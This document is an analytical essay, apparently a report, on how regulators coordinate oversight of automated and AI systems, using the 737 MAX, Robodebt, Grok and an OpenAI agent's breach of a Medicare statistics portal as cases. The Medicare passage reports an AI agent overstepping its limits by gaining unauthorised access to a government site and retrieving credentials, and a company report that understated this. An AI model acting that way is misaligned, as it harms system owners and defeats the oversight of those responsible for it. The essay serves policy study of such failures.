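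A separate FAA board assessed what training pilots would need. It was not fully aware of MCAS either, because someone decided during certification to remove the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. Pilots are unlikely to know about a system missing from their manuals, and may not recognise when it malfunctions.

Following the FAA's rule for modified aircraft did not expose the problem. The rule requires an assessment of only the parts that have changed and any parts they affect. The 737 MAX was a new version of an old design, and some of the requirements it had to meet dated from 1967. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing and the FAA followed the rule, which worked for separate changes but dealt inadequately with their cumulative effect. Under Yoo's account of modularity, this weakness would be expected where parts on either side of a boundary depend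 heavily on each other.

Certification also relied on the assumption that pilots would immediately relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews of the two flights did not respond that way. Test pilots who help certify an aircraft may not know everything about airline operations, and the pilots who evaluate operations may not know everything about certification. The FAA also had very few experts in how people interact with machines.

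Better coordination would probably have given the FAA a fair chance of preventing the first crash. Specialists who understood the low-speed version could have asked what would happen if its sensor failed, and the training board could have required pilots to practise for that failure. The team is more cautious and only asks whether inadequate communication was partly responsible. Coordination would not have resolved the staff shortage or relieved the pressure on Boeing's certifiers.

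Missing information explains the second crash less well than the first. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots what to do if the horizontal stabiliser, which MCAS controlled, moved when it shouldn't. The aircraft kept flying for four more months, until the FAA grounded it three days after the crash in Ethiopia.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. The government unlawfully claimed money from 433,000 people, according to a minister quoted in TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*.

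The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, although benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. If that person had claimed benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no income, the averaging would make them appear to owe a debt.

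The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, set out the idea for robodebt in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. The assistant director's own director shared these reservations but felt under time pressure to push the proposal forward.

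The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, sought its own legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. A former director at the department later called the advice "black and white", SBS reported from the hearings of the Royal Commission into the scheme. The Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the advice to Human Services at the time.

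The substance of the warning about Robodebt was passed on, so the failure was not simply a lack of communication between departments. In February 2015, a briefing to a minister noted that the scheme would need a change in the law, but the proposal that later went to cabinet stated that it would not.

The question arose again in 2017, after a public outcry. A senior lawyer at Human Services raised concerns that year, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). In September, the Social Services legal team sought advice that would justify the scheme's existing use of averaging, as Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. In 2018 a private law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

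Outside checks did little better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into the scheme. The Royal Commission, quoted in the Canberra Times, said the Ombudsman should have seriously considered getting independent legal advice, or at least formally recommended that Human Services get some. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, five years after the first legal warning.

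*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the Commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In its response, the Australian Government attributed ultimate responsibility to ministers of the previous government, which was politically convenient. But the Government also acknowledged the Commission's finding of serious failings in the public service and in the checks that should have stopped the scheme.

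If Social Services had shared its legal advice in November 2014, Human Services would have had to answer a plain legal objection before it built Robodebt. That might have stopped the scheme, but later events make this doubtful. Officials who had good reason to question its legality kept it running, and some looked for a justification. Their unwillingness to act contributed more to the failure than a lack of information did.

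The formula for residual risk assumes that officials act on every warning. If they act on only nine in ten of the hazards that the three checks find, the share getting through in the first example rises from 5.1 to 14.6 percent. More meetings between the two departments would not have solved this problem, because someone still had to be able and willing to stop the scheme until an independent lawyer had answered the question.

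### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its agencies but has not published the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

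The best public evidence of who knew what is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from them. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, adds the meeting on 1 September.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal |
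| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, during a review of past training and evaluation |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach does not come up |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Security staff find the email during a daily check |
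| 14 September | Staff begin to test whether the report is valid |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency informs the national cyber security centre |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. The report then took nine days to get from the Australian government's inbox to the prime minister's office, so delays inside the government account for only about a tenth of the three months.

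OpenAI's choice of channel and wording probably slowed the response. Its email reported a "security vulnerability", and the inbox it went to also received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. It was reasonable for the staff who opened the email to treat it as a possible software flaw and confirm it before alarming anyone. The email also seems to have understated what happened. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords. But its statement of 28 September, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

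The breach also fell within the remits of several bodies. The agency's security team is responsible for flaws in its website, the AI Safety Institute for models that work around restrictions, and possibly the police for unauthorised access. OpenAI emailed only the agency. Information Age reports that in November the federal police said they had not received a formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. This resembles the broken signal at Leplat's steelworks, except that here most of the bodies didn't yet know there was anything to fix.

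Australian agencies could not have prevented the breach by coordinating, because it happened almost three months before any of them heard of it. Preventing it depended on OpenAI controlling a model that it was using only internally. Earlier notice would still have helped, because the flaw remained when Services Australia tested for it in September, and someone with worse intentions could have used it in the meantime. The prime minister called the direct effects minor.

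Australia's national audit office, the ANAO, had already examined how Services Australia managed cyber security incidents, and Services Australia had agreed to ten recommendations. Australia now plans to make AI companies report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. This could prevent most of a delay like the four weeks OpenAI waited to report the breach after finding it. It would do less to shorten a period like the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach.

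## Coordination among regulators with separate remits

The Medicare breach concerned several Australian agencies, but OpenAI told only one of them. Legislators often divide responsibility for a problem among several agencies. The average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, and agencies that make policy together mostly do so by choice.

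Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe how agencies with separate remits can work together through duties to consult, written agreements, joint rules and direction from the president. Their examples come from fields such as pesticides, power lines and cars rather than AI, but the difficulty is similar because officials with different expertise each control part of one problem.

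### Duties to consult

American statutes vary in how strongly they require agencies to consult each other. Under the pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies before it registers a product, which changes little. When the EPA writes regulations under the same law, it must ask the agriculture and health departments for their views and publish its response to any comments they send within 30 days. The commission that licenses hydroelectric dams can reject other agencies' recommendations only if it finds that they conflict with the law, and it must publish its findings. The strictest requirements in effect give the consulted agency a veto. For example, the Interior Department can't issue certain rules on coal mining waste unless the EPA agrees.

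Courts can give a duty to consult more force than its wording suggests. When a major project might endanger protected species, federal agencies have to consult the wildlife services but don't have to follow their advice. An agency that ignores the advice still risks penalties and may lose in court, so in practice the wildlife services can often stop a project.

Consultation takes staff time at both agencies, and a veto can lead to long negotiations. Weak duties to consult fail because officials treat them as a formality or consult too late. Freeman and Rossi cite offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, where the agency that approved drilling had apparently made its decisions before the government's ocean scientists raised environmental concerns. They recommend that agencies consult early and reply in writing.

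A duty to reply would suit technical advice on AI. When the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's models, nobody had a legal duty to act on CAISI's test results. A duty to publish a response would have made the results harder to ignore, without forcing officials to follow them.

### Written agreements

Regulators most often coordinate through a memorandum of understanding, a short agreement that sets out who does what and what information the agencies will exchange. It is easy to draw up and change, but courts generally can't enforce it.

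In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for large power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 nine agencies signed another, with a lead agency for each project, deadlines and a single set of records. Freeman and Rossi credit the second agreement with preventing duplicated work, but they give no figures for how long permits took afterwards.

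Agencies also go years without updating their agreements, and a single agency can block an agreement by refusing to cooperate. The US government keeps no central list of these agreements, so outsiders may not know that an agreement exists, let alone that an agency has broken it.

### Joint rules

A joint rule binds agencies more firmly because they can change it only through another formal procedure, and courts can review it. Freeman and Rossi's main example is the 2010 standard for new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulated fuel economy in miles per gallon, while the EPA was about to regulate greenhouse gases in grams per mile. The agencies used different computer models to predict what manufacturers could achieve, and only NHTSA had the legal power to let a manufacturer pay a fine instead of complying.

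Staff from NHTSA and the EPA formed joint technical teams and met regularly, often daily. Each agency kept its own model, but NHTSA revised parts of its model using the EPA's research. The EPA had to respond to NHTSA's concern that some ways of saving fuel might make cars less safe. The agencies also designed another way to comply for small manufacturers that had been paying fines. The rule aimed for an average of 35.5 miles per gallon, or 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, by 2016.

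This is close to what engineers and lawyers need when they turn a legal requirement into a test. But the conditions were unusually good, because the president had announced the policy and the major car companies had promised not to challenge it in court. Joint rules take a lot of staff time and made up only 139 of the 3,572 federal rules issued in 2010, or 3.9 percent. Freeman and Rossi think that where agencies disagree strongly, someone must have the power to settle the dispute.

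### Direction from the centre of government

A president can order agencies to work together, put a White House adviser in charge, or have the budget office circulate one agency's draft rule to the others. If executive agencies disagree about what the law means, they can ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinion is decisive.

Coordinating agencies uses up the president's time and influence. Comments on a draft rule often arrive after the agency has decided what to do. The review process also left out independent agencies until President Trump extended it to them by executive order in February 2025. The arrangements may not outlast the president who made them. Jimmy Carter created a council in 1978 to stop regulations from conflicting, and it disbanded after Ronald Reagan took office. Congress can make coordination more durable by writing it into law, but Shah (2018)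 warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that this may blur executive agencies' accountability to the president.

Freeman and Rossi are optimistic about coordination overall. They accept that it costs more at first, but argue that this should be weighed against the later cost of conflicting rules and duplicated work. Their argument is plausible, though their evidence consists of examples, several of which are policies Freeman had worked on at the White House. They also propose that the government start tracking what coordination costs, so the savings they expect were largely unmeasured.

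### Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Four British regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, according to RPC's *UK’s Digital Regulation Co-operation Forum announces new AI and Digital Hub Pilot* (2024). They are the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety.

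The forum is voluntary. Its members can plan research together, share staff knowledge and publish joint guidance, but the forum can't investigate a company, fine it or overrule a member. Each regulator still decides cases under its own statutes. The Equality and Human Rights Commission isn't a member, so its members could discuss a hiring program's use of personal data without the regulator that handles discrimination.

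The DRCF's best-known work on AI is the AI and Digital Hub, a year-long pilot that advised companies. Companies submitted questions through a single point of access, and each question had to fall within the remits of at least two DRCF members. For instance, a firm that wanted a chatbot to suggest investments from customers' bank records might need advice from both the financial regulator and the ICO. According to Freshfields' *Turning regulatory clarity into a competitive edge*, the advice was free and informal. The DRCF also planned to publish anonymised cases so that other companies could learn from them.

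The DRCF evaluated its pilot in *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI and Digital Hub pilot report* (2025) summarises the conclusion that such a service can offer significant value to both companies and regulators. Participating businesses reported that they understood the rules better and felt more confident in their decisions, according to MLex's *UK plans improved hub for AI regulation advice following pilot*.

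These results are encouraging but weak. The businesses had chosen to apply, and their greater confidence about the rules doesn't show that they complied with them. Judging whether joint advice prevented harm would require comparing these businesses' later products with those of similar businesses that got no advice.

In October 2025 the forum announced a successor, a "Thematic Innovation Hub" that focused first on AI agents (MLex, *UK digital regulators launch innovation hub with initial focus on agentic AI*, 2025). An advice service reaches only companies that ask for advice, however. The members also compare how they use AI in their own work. *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes joint work on writing prompts, detecting harm to consumers and testing tools before wider use. A voluntary forum suits this cooperation because every regulator gains and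 none has to give up control of its decisions.

### The authorities under the EU's AI Act

The EU has put more of its coordination into law. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and moved more supervision to the European Commission's AI Office. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the regulation to July 2026.

The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models, and it is now also the only supervisor under the AI Act for many products built on such a model when the same company or corporate group developed both, and for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI covered by certain product safety laws, some high-risk systems, and AI used by police, border authorities, courts and financial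 institutions. National authorities supervise those, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. This division took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026).

The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a medical device containing AI. If the device used another company's general-purpose model, both regulators would be involved.

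The Act gives three other kinds of body a role but not the power to order a company to change its product. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and gives advice. A scientific panel of independent experts helps the AI Office with technical questions. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

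The Act sets out in some detail what these bodies pass to one another:

| From | To | What the sender passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | AI Office | Alerts about general-purpose models that may pose serious risks |
| AI Office | National market surveillance authority | Information about a general-purpose model that the authority needs to finish investigating a high-risk system |
| Market surveillance authority | Fundamental-rights body | Reports of serious incidents that involve fundamental rights |
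| Fundamental-rights body | Market surveillance authority | Requests for a technical test when documents don't show whether a system violated someone's rights |
| Market surveillance authority | Commission and other member states | Notice of action against a system whose risks extend beyond one country |
| AI Board | Commission and member states | Advice on applying the Act consistently |

Requesting a test is probably the most useful of these for connecting the domains. An equality regulator may know how to recognise discrimination but have nobody who can test software. It can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test and then use the result. But the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, so many of the documents that such a request would start from are not yet required.

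Member states had until August 2025 to appoint their regulators. On 2 December 2026, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not done so, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary, according to Politico's reporting in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. That leaves 13 of the 27 member states with permanent regulators. An equality body in Austria, for example, would have trouble finding an authority to ask for a test.

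### The US federal count

The United States has no general AI statute that assigns these roles. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that as of July 2025, federal agencies' own work with AI was subject to 94 requirements that applied across the government or had government-wide implications. It also found that ten executive branch oversight and advisory groups then had a role in AI.

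The total is not very informative by itself, since one requirement may be a small reporting task and another a major programme. An earlier GAO review gives better evidence about coordination. Central direction had failed at an early step, because the White House science office had not told agencies which of them had to meet particular AI requirements. Of 23 agencies, ten had met every requirement specific to them, twelve had met only some, and one was exempt.

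### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. From December 2025, users could ask it to edit photographs they uploaded, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wegen Grok*. On 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, users began asking it to undress real women and children.

The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

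Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and X first restricted the feature on 8 January. The formal investigations came later:

| Opened in 2026 | Body | Law | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom | UK Online Safety Act | Did X assess the risk of illegal images, reduce it and remove them quickly? |
| 26 January | European Commission | EU Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? |
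| 3 February | ICO | UK data protection law | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build in suitable safeguards? |
| 17 February | Irish Data Protection Commission | EU General Data Protection Regulation | Did X meet its duties when Grok processed people's personal data? |

Ireland's data protection commission leads for the whole EU because X has its European headquarters in Ireland, as Mint's *Ireland’s data protection regulator launches inquiry into X’s Grok AI* explains. French police searched X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation that also covers Holocaust denial and the network's algorithms, according to Fakti.bg's *Grok under investigation for sexual deepfakes*. In September, Ireland's media regulator opened a separate case about X's age checks. It was the first formal investigation under the Online Safety Code, according to Molloy (2026) in *Investigation commenced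 into X under Online Safety Code*.

The first investigation opened 12 days after the flood of images began, and the Irish data inquiry opened after 48 days. That is fast for regulators, but too slow to affect the worst of the flood. Ofcom's early contact may have contributed to X's first restrictions, but the public outcry may have too. The restrictions did not fully work. According to Mint, Reuters found in February that Grok still produced such images.

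Reaching a decision has taken much longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open on 14 October. During the investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints about it. The European Commission's case was still pending in early December, according to Vergnolle.

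### Whether the regulators shared evidence

In February Ofcom (2026) reported that it was in "close contact" with the ICO, and the ICO (2026) described its work with Ofcom as a partnership. Ofcom did not mention sharing evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the two regulators did more than tell each other their plans.

Ofcom and the ICO had plenty of information to share, since both would want to know what xAI did to stop Grok from digitally undressing people, when xAI acted, and whether the safeguards worked. Digital Policy Alert (2026) also records a "behavioural audit" in February and March, in which Ofcom researchers used their own accounts to examine X and Grok. The results could help the ICO judge xAI's safeguards, if Ofcom shares them.

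The two investigations also differ in scope. Ofcom explained that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers services where users share content or search the web. If someone edits a classmate's photograph in the Grok app and never posts it, Ofcom can do little about the image, but the ICO can still investigate whether xAI used the classmate's personal data lawfully. Overlapping remits helped here, but the ICO could do much less about an image of an invented person, who has no personal data to protect.

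Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls the ICO's case arguably the more straightforward of the two because it raises familiar legal questions. This is another reason to keep both investigations, since one may succeed even if the other stalls.

### What coordination could have changed

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok was part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The Commission is also examining whether X had to submit a separate assessment before it introduced Grok's features, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

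The Commission might have learned of the danger in time if it had insisted on a proper assessment before launch. That would have required it to enforce one law, without coordinating with other regulators. Vergnolle also relays a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and closer cooperation among regulators would have done little to change that.

The EU has since closed part of the gap. A ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Because Grok is part of a very large platform, the AI Office would probably handle a similar case under the AI Act. Other Commission staff already enforce the Digital Services Act against X, and Ireland's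 Data Protection Commission would still handle data protection.

Small "nudification" sites are harder to deal with. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found manipulated images of only eight still online. They also found pages about 22 members with links to tools for making such images. Some of these 22 may also be among the 50.

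Shultz and colleagues argue that EU law puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small and often foreign sites. The law also relies on victims to find and report the images. A victim may have to work out whether to complain to the platform, a data protection authority, a national AI authority or the AI Office, so the division among regulators creates work for the person least able to do it. Nine of the ten most popular sites of this kind in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to the same think tank's figures in UA.News.

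### Obstacles to working together

Regulators can't always share what they know. British law generally bars Ofcom from disclosing information about a business without its consent, with exceptions that include helping certain other authorities do their jobs. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. These rules matter because a company will be less open with a regulator if it expects its secrets to spread. A written agreement can help by settling in advance what agencies may share. In 2005, the US energy and futures commissions agreed on how the energy commission could request confidential trading data from the futures commission and who it could then show the data to.

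Unequal budgets and expertise are another problem. Freeman and Rossi point out that an agency needs staff to comment on another agency's plans, and suggest that the deciding agency pay part of the cost. Otherwise the right to comment mostly benefits agencies that can already afford specialists. Agencies can cooperate without equal expertise, as NHTSA did when it used the EPA's research on cars, but the weaker agency needs enough expertise to question what it receives.

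Officials also guard their own agencies' remits. Freeman and Rossi see some benefit in this, because the agencies will watch each other closely. The danger is that companies play the agencies off against each other. During the financial crisis of 2008, large banks appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, which appears to have weakened the agency responsible for dealing with failing banks. When regulators publicly agree on a position, a company can't easily get a better answer from a second regulator.

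Regulators sometimes disagree even though each may be right under its own law. For example, an online safety regulator may want strict age checks, while a data protection regulator worries about the identity documents websites would collect to carry them out. The DRCF can bring Ofcom and the ICO together to discuss such a disagreement but can't decide between them. The AI Act lets the Commission decide when one country objects to another's action against an AI system, but this power doesn't settle conflicts between the AI Act and data protection law.

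Freeman and Rossi cite the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010, as an arbiter for financial regulators, though its recommendations in disputes between agencies aren't binding. Legislators could give an arbiter for AI binding authority, but they would first have to specify which law takes priority, and they may have given the regulators conflicting duties partly to avoid that choice.

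## Assessments, standards and audits that combine the three domains

An arbiter can help only after regulators notice that they disagree. A shared document can reveal a disagreement earlier, because specialists from different domains have to answer one question together. Suppose a European city wants to buy a program that selects welfare claims for investigation. Before deciding, officials need to know how often the program is wrong and whether the law lets them investigate people on that basis. They also need to consider whether it is acceptable to put poor families through an investigation because of a statistical pattern.

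Four instruments can put those answers in front of the people who decide:

| | What goes in | Who contributes | What comes out | Who may act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights impact assessment | Plans for use, groups affected, the developer's information about risks | The organisation that will use the system | A completed questionnaire | That organisation, or a market surveillance authority |
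| Standard and conformity assessment | Legal requirements, engineering practice, test results | Standards committees, the developer, sometimes a notified body | A declaration that the system complies | A market surveillance authority |
| Safety case | Test results, safeguards, reasoning that links them | The developer, ideally with outside critics | An argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use | Whoever approves the release |
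| Outside audit | Records, interviews, sometimes access to the system | An independent auditor | A report | Managers, the board, regulators or customers |

### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect and how, made before the system goes into use. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require certain "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assess its impact on fundamental rights. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* lists the deployers covered as public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer using a hiring model would usually be exempt.

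The city would have to describe:

1. how its staff will use the program;
2. for how long and how often;
3. which groups of people the program may affect;
4. what harm those groups may suffer, taking into account the developer's information;
5. how people will oversee the program;
6. what the city will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Nobody in the city could answer all of this alone, because the welfare office knows how staff handle claims, the developer knows the error rates, and a lawyer knows what a wrongly accused family can appeal against. But Article 27 doesn't specify which professions must take part, and its six items don't include consulting the people affected. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests complaint procedures and other arrangements for redress, but recitals don't create duties by themselves.

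The city then sends the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, but doesn't have to wait for approval. If the city identifies a serious risk and writes down a weak remedy, the authority has to notice this and use its other powers.

The AI Office published a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the public can comment until 15 January 2027, and volunteers will try the draft on their own systems. The trial should reveal confusing questions, but a longer study would be needed to find out whether completing the questionnaire changes anyone's decision.

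How assessors combine their findings also matters. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. If an assessor did number the levels, and the city's program scored 4 for discrimination and 1 for each of three other rights, the average would be 1.75. That sounds mild, even if one ethnic group faced most of the wrongful investigations.

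Critics usually say that impact assessments turn into form-filling. A city may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on the developer's, although the developer may know nothing about the city's claimants. It may also reuse parts of the separate assessment that data protection law requires. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the two assessments, is 64 pages long. Busy officials will be tempted to fill in a document of that length by copying the previous year's answers.

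A standard form does, however, let an authority compare many cities' answers and spot the copied ones, and reuse gives staff more time for new questions. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises researchers on combining the rights assessment with ethics review and on involving the people affected, which would bring in reviewers who can question the answers.

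*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) compares decisions under Article 27 to national rules on how shops sell goods, and concludes that the affected developers can't challenge those decisions under EU internal market law or fundamental rights law. If this conclusion is right, the assessment gives member states real power, since a public body could reject a product that had passed every check required for sale.

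Robodebt suggests that an Article 27 assessment can reveal a flaw in a system but may not stop its use. A question about claimants with irregular incomes would have quickly exposed the flaw in income averaging, and an outside authority would have received the answer. But Australian officials already had legal advice against the scheme and went ahead, and Article 27 wouldn't have required them to stop.

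### Technical standards and conformity assessment

A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, test or manage something. As the European Ombudsman explains, a recognised standards organisation writes the EU's "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and companies can use them to show that they comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act.

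Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities then assume that the developer meets the corresponding legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. A lawyer can therefore rely on an engineer's work without repeating it.

The standards took longer than legislators had planned. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines before the rules took effect. The law firms Cooley and Cuatrecasas give the dates of the amending law and the new deadlines, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* gives the date of the first standard.

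| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the law that postpones the high-risk rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk rules |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the first harmonised standard under the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for standalone systems, such as those used in hiring or welfare |
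| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices |

The first standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 covers how a developer organises its work, such as its procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. A different article covers accuracy, so a developer could follow EN 18286 and still sell the city a program that accuses too many innocent people.

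Conformity assessment comes next. For most standalone systems, including the city's program, the developer checks its own product against the Act and signs the declaration. For AI in regulated products, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm that a product remains high-risk even if its manufacturer applies harmonised standards and checks compliance internally, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Some companies had hoped for the opposite interpretation.

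### Questions of value in standards committees

Critics object that standards bodies decide questions of value without a democratic mandate. For example, a committee might write that a welfare program may wrongly flag at most one innocent family for every fraud it finds. That limit would be a political decision about how much suspicion poor people should put up with, even though it looks like an engineering tolerance.

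Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, alleges in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the European committees on AI and that companies are writing the rules for their own products in private. The group raised its concerns with the European Commission, which replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of a code of conduct that binds all participants.

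After that answer, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It objected that CEN and CENELEC need not publish participants' names or the minutes of meetings, and that the Commission hadn't ensured a balance of interests, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, thanked the Commission for its constructive engagement and detailed reply of February 2026. On 27 November she nevertheless asked it to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

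*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among policy specialists convened by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. One participant argued that countries with different politics can agree on standards because standards aren't political instruments, and that writing human rights into them would erode this consensus. Another view was that standards must take account of human rights and constitutional commitments.

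The first participant has a good point about measurement, since people who disagree about welfare fraud can still agree on how to count false accusations. The argument is much weaker for thresholds, because a committee that sets one takes a political position even if it doesn't mention rights. The committee could sensibly specify how developers measure and report errors, and leave an elected or accountable body to decide how many errors are too many.

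*What Does AI Success Look Like?* analysed 13 documents that the EU, the United Nations and similar bodies published between 2018 and 2025, and found that EU texts shifted from ethical to technical terms. A legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand, and software sorted the text of all 13 into topics, which two specialists then labelled. The later EU documents focused on enforcement, risk classification and technical compliance. Accountability, a core principle for the EU's expert group in 2018, became less prominent, and recent EU texts discussed the environment much less than those of other international bodies.

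Some of this change was bound to happen, because the early EU documents were mostly ethics guidelines, while the later ones were a statute and instructions for applying it. One would expect to find compliance language in a statute. With only 13 documents, eight of them from the EU, the analysis can't separate a change in priorities from a change in the type of document. It does show which words the engineers and lawyers who carry out the rules will read.

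The paper's classification also suggests a limit on what companies should assess for themselves. It treats discrimination as a risk that an organisation can manage with outside oversight, because people have some understanding of how to assess it, but places harm to democracy and human dignity among the risks that nobody yet understands well enough to delegate with confidence.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Offshore oil, nuclear power and military aviation have long used them. The developer has to state its claims and explain why the evidence supports them, rather than leave readers to work this out from test results.

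For a frontier model, the top claim might be that releasing it won't noticeably increase serious cyberattacks. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, for instance that:

- attackers would need the model to do certain tasks;
- the tests are at least as easy as those tasks;
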